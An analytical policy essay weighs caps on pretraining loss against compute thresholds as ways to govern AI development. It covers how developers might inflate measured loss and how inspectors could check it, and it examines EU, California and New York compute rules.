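
### Similar losses, different scores

Kaplan compares the losses of several models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reports them. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the same models with rounded scores for Claude. The losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

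| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, but its loss is only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher. Even if the lower loss accounted for all 10 of those points, at the same rate o3's reduction would account for less than one point. The other 21 or so must come mostly from post-training and from reasoning at inference time.

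A supporter of loss limits could reply that GPT-4.5 was the better base model, and that it might have beaten o3 if OpenAI had trained it to write out long reasoning before answering, as o1 and o3 do. On this view, the limit would have stopped the model with more potential, which is reasonable for an early warning. But as a limit on what companies may build, it would have allowed o3, the more capable of the two finished models.

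Kaplan's figures for 2026 show loss and capability in much closer agreement. 机器之心 gives both numbers for seven recent Claude models, three of them unreleased. Their losses run from 0.250 down to 0.225 and their AECI scores from 169.9 up to 186.3. The model with the lower loss has the lower score in only one of the 21 possible pairs. That pair is an internal model from August and Opus 5.5, with losses of 0.238 and 0.243 and scores of 175.8 and 177.4.

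Some of this agreement is inevitable, because both measures improve with time. But it also suggests that Kaplan's examples come from an unusual period. In 2024 and early 2025, companies were introducing large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, so some models had a lot of it and others very little. Now that all the leading models get a lot, differences between base models may matter more again. Loss could fail in the same way the next time a company finds a new method of improving models after pretraining.

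### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov published the most direct estimate of these gains on 30 November 2026. He took every open-weight reasoning model with a public ECI score and an available base model, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too big for his machine. For the remaining 19, he fitted a linear equation:

ECI = a + b × (base-model loss) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c gives the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The fit is close (R² = 0.90).

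To estimate overall progress, he used Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier trend and found that the best open-weight models had gained 13.3 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Simple changes to the method barely affected the result. Harsher changes, such as using only one company's models, moved it more, but the error bars always included 52%.

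Ivanov infers that a cap on base-model loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. If nobody could lower loss further, a gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months, with an interval of 16 to 34 months. He doesn't think this counts against a cap, since halving the rate is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount of slowdown.

"At most" relies on gains at a fixed loss continuing at least as fast under a cap as they do now. They might speed up, because companies would have a strong incentive to move staff and computing power into post-training. They might also slow down, because of what the coefficient c measures.

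It measures everything that improves over time at a given loss, not just post-training. Newer models may have learned from better pretraining data, which can raise ability without changing loss on ordinary text, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found. Developers of open-weight models can also train them on the answers of stronger closed models. If a cap held back the closed models, open-weight developers would gain less from this.

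Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially in a world with a cap, where post-training and longer reasoning would be the only ways left to improve. Kaplan's table suggests that closed models can improve much faster than 6.9 points a year. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 AECI points between June 2024 and February 2025, or about 16 a year, at the same loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, or 24 a year. The AECI and the ECI are different scales, so the comparison is rough. But Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came from introducing reasoning. Another advance of that size would make a cap on loss much less effective than he estimates.

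But that jump may be hard to repeat. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong commentary, suggests that METR's time horizon grew faster because reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with the scale of pretraining. If so, the speedup would be a one-time effect that moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

This is plausible because reinforcement learning becomes more expensive to scale up as its share of the training budget grows. If it takes 1% of the budget, a developer can multiply it by 50 and increase the total by only about half. Once it takes 50%, multiplying it by 50 again would require a budget more than 25 times as large. Companies under a cap could still find more efficient methods, but they could no longer count on scaling up reinforcement learning this much for a small increase in budget.

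### Loss and capability sped up at different times

The best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed for most of the faster period.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around 2024 on three of its four capability measures. Companies made several changes within a few months of each other that year. They used more computation when running models, did more reinforcement learning, and had models produce reasoning tokens, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the speedup. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, an index based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch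 AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight constraints.

By contrast, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast in 2026. Their estimate leaves out the company's unreleased model and depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, gives METR's range as about four to ten times. Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at the corresponding time, although METR would expect one if loss reflects some aspects of intelligence.

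Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation on 5 December. As Techkoll reports, they think models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, such as those used for reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even if loss barely changes. The balance between improvements in loss and in token use has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Both capability indices let a model use output tokens flexibly.

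Suppose that better use of output tokens added 12 points to a company's ECI score in 2025 and lower loss added 2, while in 2026 better token use added 4 and lower loss added 10. The score would have risen by 14 points in both years, even though loss improved much faster in 2026.

METR could test this hypothesis by scoring OpenAI's models again with reasoning switched off, or with a small, fixed number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, these scores should show a break in early 2026. If they don't, OpenAI's loss may have fallen for reasons that have little to do with general ability. For example, Toby Ord suspects that newer models trained on more code.

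In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation for the fall in loss. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model known as Spud and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If gw is right, the steep decline is partly catch-up and probably won't last. That would explain why loss fell so fast, but not why the capability indices didn't speed up with it, so METR's hypothesis or something similar is still needed.

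Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In a post added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) in November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. People have attributed that change to coding agents helping with AI development, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

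If so, a cap on loss would not have prevented either acceleration. But Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell between February 2025 and April 2026, so a better base model may account for some of the improvement. To separate the two effects, researchers need experiments that control how much of each kind of training a model gets.

### Better base models gain more from reinforcement learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran such an experiment with chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

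In chess, the researchers could vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning with little compute and check each move exactly. They tried 36 combinations and measured how often a model solved puzzles of intermediate difficulty on a single try. At a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss did better. The rank correlation between loss and performance strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning grew, so loss predicted performance better after a lot of reinforcement learning than before any.

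Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. Shen and colleagues combined the two findings in one equation:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the success rate, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation used for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference value of C. f gives the success rate when C equals C_ref, and g gives the gain in success rate from each tenfold increase in C.

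A language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text, showed the same pattern. Versions with more pretraining did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster.

These results are compatible with Kaplan's table. Shen and colleagues compared models that had the same amount of reinforcement learning, whereas o3 had much more training in reasoning than GPT-4.5. Loss can be a good guide to a finished model's abilities, but only among models with the same later training.

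The equation also shows how a developer under a loss limit could use more reinforcement learning to make up for a weaker base model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning adds 8 percentage points to the success rate, and that the next permitted reduction in loss would have added 4. The developer could gain the same 4 points by using about 3.2 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. But gaining 24 points this way would take 1,000 times as much, unless the developer found a more efficient method. A cap on loss might therefore have little effect at first and slow progress much more later.

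Two developers at the same loss limit could also gain from reinforcement learning at different rates. In Shen and colleagues' fit, the number of pretraining tokens affected the rate of improvement more than model size did. A smaller model trained for longer can reach the same loss as a larger one trained briefly, and the equation predicts that the smaller model will then gain more from each increase in reinforcement learning. Springer and colleagues found catastrophic overtraining, which suggests that this advantage has limits.

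Shen and colleagues treat their equation as a local trend because gains have to level off as a model nears a perfect score. Their chess models were also very small by current standards. The best split of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning may shift with scale. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. If this continues at larger scales, more of a finished model's ability will come from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

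### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

A loss limit would work better in the long run if post-training could only bring out what a model had already learned. *Continually self-improving AI* argues that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. Researchers disagree about how far this holds. *EvoLM* (2025) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning amplified existing behaviours, along with doubts that it produces fundamentally new reasoning.

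Experiments give the idea some support. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning problems to control what a model had seen. Post-training genuinely improved reasoning only when pretraining had already established the basic skills. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a whole model failed to add missing skills unless it lasted about as long as pretraining, which amounts to continued pretraining. Some of these skills appear late. Models with 8 billion parameters began to combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step only after a trillion tokens.

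In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning made larger models more likely to solve a puzzle on a single try, but hardly increased their chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. They mostly became more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally. On harder puzzles, however, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's top three choices, though it also reinforced wrong moves.

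This makes the ceiling hard to locate, but doesn't refute the idea of one, because a probability below 5% is not zero. If later training can turn a move the model almost never chose into one it prefers, tests of the base model may give little sign of what the finished model will do. The same could be true of a long cyberattack, where a base model might know every technique but almost never combine them successfully.

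*Physics of Language Models* advises developers to mix in reasoning examples early in pretraining rather than saving them for later. Following this advice would also weaken the link between loss and ability, because a base model could gain more of the skills that reinforcement learning builds on while its loss on ordinary code or prose stayed much the same. Even if pretraining does set a ceiling, two models with equal loss could have different ceilings.

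## How measured loss could be manipulated and checked

Developers have so far measured pretraining loss to lower it. A limit based on loss would give them a reason to keep the measured value high while making the model as capable as before. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can be arbitrarily capable.

### The missing letter

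Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens that actually appear. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the total before averaging, and one given a probability of one in a billion adds 20.7. Each further tenfold drop in probability adds another 2.3 nats. The penalty has no upper limit, so a single probability of zero makes the average infinite, however well the model predicts the other tokens. In an accuracy score, one token can count as at most one mistake.

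A company wouldn't have to set the probability of the letter Z to zero. If one token in 500 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a trillion, each adds 27.6 nats, which raises the average loss by about 0.055. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then measure about 0.735. The company could block the letter only in the version it submits for measurement and sell the same model without the block.

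Larsen and colleagues, who use the same example, think this attack would be quite obvious but that subtler versions are likely. For instance, a company could add a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary and train the model to give it a probability of 5% everywhere. Since the token never occurs in real text, every real token gets only 95% of the probability it would otherwise get, and loss rises by 0.051 (−ln 0.95). The model still ranks the real tokens in the same order. The company's software skips the meaningless token when customers use the model, so nobody notices a difference.

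At the pace Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate for OpenAI's models in 2026, an extra 0.05 in loss equals almost four months of progress. A rule could cap the penalty for any one token at, say, 10 nats, which would reduce the effect of the missing Z to 0.02. The cap would not stop the meaningless-token trick, because that spreads a small penalty over the whole text.

### Ordinary choices that raise loss

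机器之心 reports that Kaplan invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target. He doesn't assume deliberate cheating. A company under a limit gains nothing from a lower loss, so it will make many small technical decisions differently, and the measured loss will drift upwards. Kaplan names several choices that could raise the loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning, though the claim is more plausible for some than for others.

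One way a company could raise a base model's measured loss is to skip lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining. A lower learning rate makes the training steps smaller, which stops the parameters from overshooting the point of lowest loss. Without this reduction, the base model has a higher loss but much the same knowledge, and the company can lower the learning rate during post-training instead. Some earlier work found that skipping the reduction even helped later fine-tuning, so a company could do it in good faith.

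Auxiliary objectives are tasks a model is trained on alongside predicting the next token. For example, a developer might also train it to predict the token four places ahead, hoping that it learns to plan. Because the same parameters must serve both objectives, next-token loss may end at, say, 0.72 instead of 0.70. Whether ability suffers depends on the objective. Liu and colleagues designed one that made a model's internal representations less useful while leaving its loss almost unchanged, so an objective that makes them more useful with just as little change in loss is at least conceivable. Developers already have good reasons to experiment with auxiliary objectives, so an inspector could hardly treat every use of them as evasion.

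A company could also replace next-token prediction with another method, such as text diffusion, which is Kaplan's example. The loss calculated for a diffusion model is usually too high, even if everyone involved is honest. Because it is a different kind of model, it may be better or worse at the tasks customers care about.

Training on text formatted differently from the test is probably the most innocent way to raise measured loss, and the least harmful to ability. Code contains many tokens that only control layout, such as line breaks and indentation. Suppose these make up a tenth of the test's tokens, and the model would normally give them a probability of 0.9. If the company has trained it on files with a different layout, that probability might fall to 0.4, which would raise average loss by 0.08. The model understands the code just as well, and post-training will teach it new formats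 anyway.

Larsen and colleagues add unusual tokenizers to the list. Bits per byte corrects for the number of tokens, but not for a model that has learned several ways of splitting the same word into tokens. Some developers vary the splits during training to make a model less sensitive to spelling. Such a model might give a probability of 0.3 to "kettle" as "kett" and "le", and another 0.3 to "ke" and "ttle". Its total probability for the word is 0.6, a loss of 0.51 nats, but a test that scores only the standard split records 0.3, a loss of 1.20 nats.

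Kaplan says a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, and that they might also quietly move next-token prediction into that stage. A company could end pretraining at 0.701, just above a limit of 0.70, record the result, and then reward the model for predicting ordinary text during what it calls reinforcement learning. This amounts to further pretraining, so the model's ability would rise while the recorded loss stayed at 0.701. Intent can again be hard to establish, because mixing ordinary text into later training helps a model retain what it has learned, and a developer might do it for that reason alone.

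### How cheap is it to raise loss?

On the day the proposal appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that perplexity is "very Goodhartable", because it must be easy to increase it while only trivially hurting the capabilities a developer cares about. Two weeks later, Kaplan argued that a worse pretraining loss costs a company almost nothing, because neither its customers nor its staff directly want a low one. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the same conclusion. Kaplan added that to look weaker on a broad capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. That comparison is a little generous to capability tests, since a company can also lower its score by making only a half-hearted effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

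Davidmanheim replied to Stein-Perlman that a base model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible metrics, but conceded that a developer could game it fairly easily by sabotaging its model's predictions on a given dataset. Larsen and colleagues also consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

A developer would find it very hard to fake a low loss on text the model has never seen, because the model has to predict the text, but could easily fake a high loss, because a good predictor can always be made to look worse. Faisal reports Kaplan's remark that a model's loss usually shows the least it can do, not the most. Kaplan was discussing the gains from reinforcement learning, but the point also applies to manipulation. A limit depends on knowing the most a model can do, so Kaplan and Stein-Perlman are right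 about loss figures that nobody checks.

Deliberate manipulation would take more than "almost nothing". Companies use loss to forecast how large runs will turn out and to choose between training methods, so a company that falsified its reported loss would need to keep the true figure for its own research. It would then have two sets of numbers and some employees who knew about both. The choices Kaplan describes are a harder problem, because a company that makes them openly, for reasons it can defend, leaves no such evidence.

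### What an inspector would need

An inspector needs access to the base model to check a reported loss. The company could hand over the parameters, but these are among its most valuable secrets and a thief could copy them. It could instead run the model itself and return the probability the model gave to each true token (the one that actually comes next in the test text), but a company that knows the true token can make up that probability.

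The inspector could get around this by asking for the model's full list of next-token probabilities before revealing which token comes next. Huang and colleagues found that about 3 million characters of text were enough for a stable result. At four characters per token, that is about 750,000 tokens, so with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens the lists would contain 150 billion numbers. That is manageable, and the inspector could also check a random sample of positions. A full list would expose the meaningless token at once. It would not prove that the company had used the real model, so the inspector would also have to watch the software run, or run it on the company's premises.

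The test text should be secret and new. For most benchmarks, secrecy stops companies from training on the answers. Under a loss limit, it would stop them from deliberately raising a model's loss on a known dataset, which Davidmanheim thinks is trivial to do. OpenAI measured its published losses on its own code, which is reasonable for voluntary disclosure but not for enforcement. An outside body would have to supply its own text, written after the model's training data ends. It should probably use each text only once, because the company's computers have to process the text to score it.

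The company could also submit the wrong model, presenting a smaller, weaker one left over from trial runs as the base of its next product. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file of parameters, would identify the file the inspector measured, because changing even one parameter changes the code. To connect that file to the finished model, the inspector could use the company's records to repeat the first steps of post-training and a few randomly chosen later stretches. The results would match only approximately, because calculations spread over thousands of chips are rarely exactly repeatable, but a substituted starting model would give completely different parameters.

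Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to also read the pretraining algorithms and datasets to check for anything resembling the letter-Z attack. Records of the learning rate, objectives, data and loss at regular intervals would help them, as would the company's own loss forecasts. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of larger models to within 0.7%, or about 0.005 at a loss of 0.70. If a company's final loss were 0.05 above its forecast, auditors would have good reason to ask why. This check would fail if the company had used the same unusual method in its trial runs, because the forecast would then include the distortion.

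These checks are far more intrusive than counting the operations in a training run. Kaplan wants embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access as staff. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them. These evaluators could do much of the checking if their terms cover base models and training records as well as finished models.

### Undoing the distortion

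Reading code and data takes judgement, and Larsen and colleagues admit that what counts as gaming may be unclear. A rule could avoid some disputes about this by correcting every company's measurement in the same way, whatever the motive. The corrections below are proposals.

Larsen and colleagues suggest an elicitation pass, a round of training meant to bring out abilities that a company has deliberately hidden. If this were standard procedure, every base model would get the same short fine-tune before measurement. The fine-tune would use ordinary text in the format of the test, with plain next-token prediction and a falling learning rate. The model would start using Z again, stop predicting the meaningless token, adjust to the layout and move closer to its lowest loss.

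If the fine-tune is too short, some of the distortion will remain, and if it is too long, the model will learn new things and even an honest developer's loss will fall. The inspector could put a trusted reference model through the same procedure. If the reference model's loss falls by 0.01 and the company's model's loss falls by 0.06, the other 0.05 is probably ability that the first measurement missed. A difference in layout could also produce this gap, so it isn't necessarily evidence of cheating.

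A short fine-tune can't make up for what a model never learned. Larsen and colleagues worry about training data that worsens perplexity in a way that is hard to undo through elicitation. O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering out biology data suggests that such gaps can persist, since their models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject. A company that knew roughly what the test contained could leave out kinds of text that weigh heavily in it but matter little to customers. If a quarter of the test were poetry, for example, a company selling a coding assistant could drop poetry from its training data with very little harm to its product.

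Using several test sets would make manipulation harder. In Ivanov's sample of 19 open-weight models, losses on code, web text and miscellaneous material were strongly correlated, which gives a rough idea of how closely results should agree when nobody has manipulated them. His sample included no manipulated models, so it doesn't show how large a disagreement should count as suspicious. An inspector might find that a company's loss is 20% below the reference model's on code and web text but only 5% below it on scientific papers. That could be sabotage, or the company may simply have little interest in science. The rule could apply the limit to the test set on which the model does best relative to the reference model, so that the company would gain nothing from doing badly on one set. The drawback is that specialised models would reach the limit early.

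Another remedy is to count the lowest loss over all of a model's checkpoints, including those from post-training. This would catch a company that damaged its model's predictions just before measurement, or that continued next-token prediction but called it something else. Learning to write like an assistant in post-training tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the later checkpoints would need the standard fine-tune as well. The company would have to save checkpoints at fixed intervals, because otherwise it could discard those with the lowest loss.

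Taking the lowest of many measurements introduces a small bias against the developer. If 100 checkpoints had the same true loss, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the lowest would typically be about 0.0125 too low, more than half the width of Pachocki's window. The real bias would be smaller, because measurements on the same text tend to have errors in the same direction. The bigger weakness is that taking the lowest measurement doesn't catch methods that keep measured loss high throughout the run, such as an auxiliary objective.

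Larsen and colleagues don't expect any version of the rule to be right the first time. They hope companies would adopt a baseline standard and amend it as problems appeared, and they think egregious gaming would most likely be discovered. They also want a reasonable third party to adjudicate, which Pachocki's proposal does not provide for. Without one, each amendment would need the agreement of the companies it was meant to restrain.

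### What a loss curve tells rivals

Companies have usually kept their loss figures secret, both to avoid scrutiny and because loss reflects the quality of their data, model designs and training methods before any product is on sale. Pachocki's figures included an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A competitor can work out from these two numbers that OpenAI has a base model a little over two months ahead of its best public one, at the company's 2026 pace. Kaplan's chart also revealed three unreleased Claude models, and he confirmed that the one with the lowest loss is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally.

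Older figures also contain useful information. Three successive Sonnet models had the same loss while their capability scores rose, so Anthropic must have found most of those gains outside pretraining. A rival who had known this in February 2025 might have moved staff and chips to reinforcement learning sooner. By late 2026 the information was much less useful, which suggests that companies could publish after a delay of about a year with little competitive harm. A delayed curve would let outsiders study how loss relates to ability, but it couldn't be used to enforce a limit.

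Companies could report their loss figures to an inspector in confidence, and the inspector could announce only whether each model was above or below the limit. A similar confidential disclosure may already have happened. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains the company's loss figures, though Calvin says he has no private information. Rivals would still learn when a company reached the limit, which is necessary because each of them is waiting on the understanding that the others are waiting too.

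Companies would reveal more to competitors by publishing results on a shared test than they have so far. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot tell from the published curves whose base models predict better, but they could from scores on a common test set. Mowshowitz wants every leading developer, including Google, to publish scores that are comparable if possible. A company that believed it was behind might welcome this more than one that believed it was ahead.

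Inspecting a company's training would put more sensitive information at risk than disclosing its loss curve. The loss shows rivals how good the company's pretraining is, but auditors would need to read its datasets, learning rates and objectives, which could show rivals how to match it.

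## Compute thresholds and how they have aged

An outsider can check training compute without seeing a developer's data, learning rates or model. Governments began tying duties to compute in 2023, when it was a good guide to which models were the most capable, but it has since become a much worse guide.

### Counting the operations

For a dense model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, the rule of thumb gives:

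C ≈ 6 × N × D

To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. Doubling the training text would raise the total to 1.26 × 10^25.

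For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters that process each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token therefore counts as a 50-billion-parameter model. Jelassi and colleagues found that such models store more facts than dense models with the same number of active parameters, so they can store more facts than dense models before reaching the same compute threshold.

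An inspector who doesn't know a model's design can estimate its training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of full speed, 10,000 of them would take about 13 weeks to perform 10^25 operations. The inspector also has to know the numerical precision used, because chips calculate faster with fewer digits. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, which argues for a hard cap on training compute, puts the possible variation from precision and chip design at a factor of ten and suggests 16-bit operations as the standard unit.

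A compute threshold also needs a definition of which training counts. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. That was sensible in 2024, but large-scale reinforcement learning has since weakened the argument. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the model crosses a threshold of 10^25 only if both count.

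### What the law attaches to the count

The EU AI Act uses cumulative training compute. According to Heim and Koessler, one of its recitals includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that a model writes) in that total. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk.

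According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. Otherwise the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

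A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. If the company can't find out the original figure, as is often the case, it can use a third of the legal threshold for a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The modifying company's duties cover only the modification. The original developer can't use the one-third rule to treat further training as a separate model, because such training belongs to the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines.

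California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute threshold at 10^26, as 机器之心 reports. Both include the figure in their definition of a frontier model, so it is a fixed threshold rather than a presumption. SB 53, as signed in September 2025, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. RAISE, as signed that December, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours.

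The difference matters most for a capable model just below the states' threshold. The EU's presumption would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, but neither state's definition would, however well the model did on tests of dangerous abilities.

### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Heim and Koessler admit that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they favour it as a regulator's first filter for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training starts, early enough to secure its computers against theft. Cloud companies can confirm it without learning how a model works. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million.

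They also consider a compute threshold hard to game, because with a given method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. A loss limit lacks this protection.

Like Koessler and colleagues, they would therefore use a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, and base a model's safeguards on the test results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for registration, where the main downside of a badly placed threshold is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

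Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". None of the policies she examined justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Small models were also overtaking much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. Better data and training methods explained much of this, and letting a model reason for longer could raise its abilities further without adding to its training compute.

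Her comparison overstates the problem a little, because it uses parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the smaller Llama on about 15 trillion. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama, so the better model needed about a fifth of the compute, not a twentieth. A fivefold difference between models released less than a year apart is still a problem for a fixed threshold.

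Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and replace compute alone with an index that includes several measures of performance. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But if it covered the top 5% and a tenth of all models became dangerous, half of the dangerous ones would go unregulated. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be covered, so the threshold would lose one of compute's main advantages.

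Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose of thresholds. They are right about the laws of the time, which mostly required reporting and testing. But even a threshold used only as a first filter fails if it misses dangerous models, and falling training costs cause it to miss them. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

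### Six times less compute each year

Ho and colleagues estimate that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a result that first took 10^26 operations gets cheaper as follows:

| Years later | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The requirement drops below 10^25 after about 15 months. By then the same model would no longer fall under the EU's presumption.

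The sixfold yearly efficiency gain is an average over leading models and may differ for small training runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A mixture-of-experts design might save only about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work this way, a small developer can't estimate the compute it needs by taking what a leading company once used and dividing by six for each year since.

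A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies build larger data centres. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. The list of regulated models therefore grows, even as models that would once have been on it fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would shorten the list but exempt more of the capable models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

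If the EU divided its compute threshold by six every year to keep it at a constant level of capability, the threshold would fall from 10^25 operations to 10^23 in about two and a half years. The Commission uses 10^23 to identify general-purpose models of any kind, so nearly all of them would then count as models with systemic risk. Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise the threshold instead, for instance if experience shows that models above it are harmless or society becomes better at dealing with attacks. Those are judgements about risk, though, and can't be made by counting operations.

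### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan's statement that in many cases "they used considerably less", and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. The figures therefore define training compute roughly as SB 53 does, and most of these models were below its threshold.

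According to 机器之心, Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute is now much less informative about a model than its pretraining loss. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

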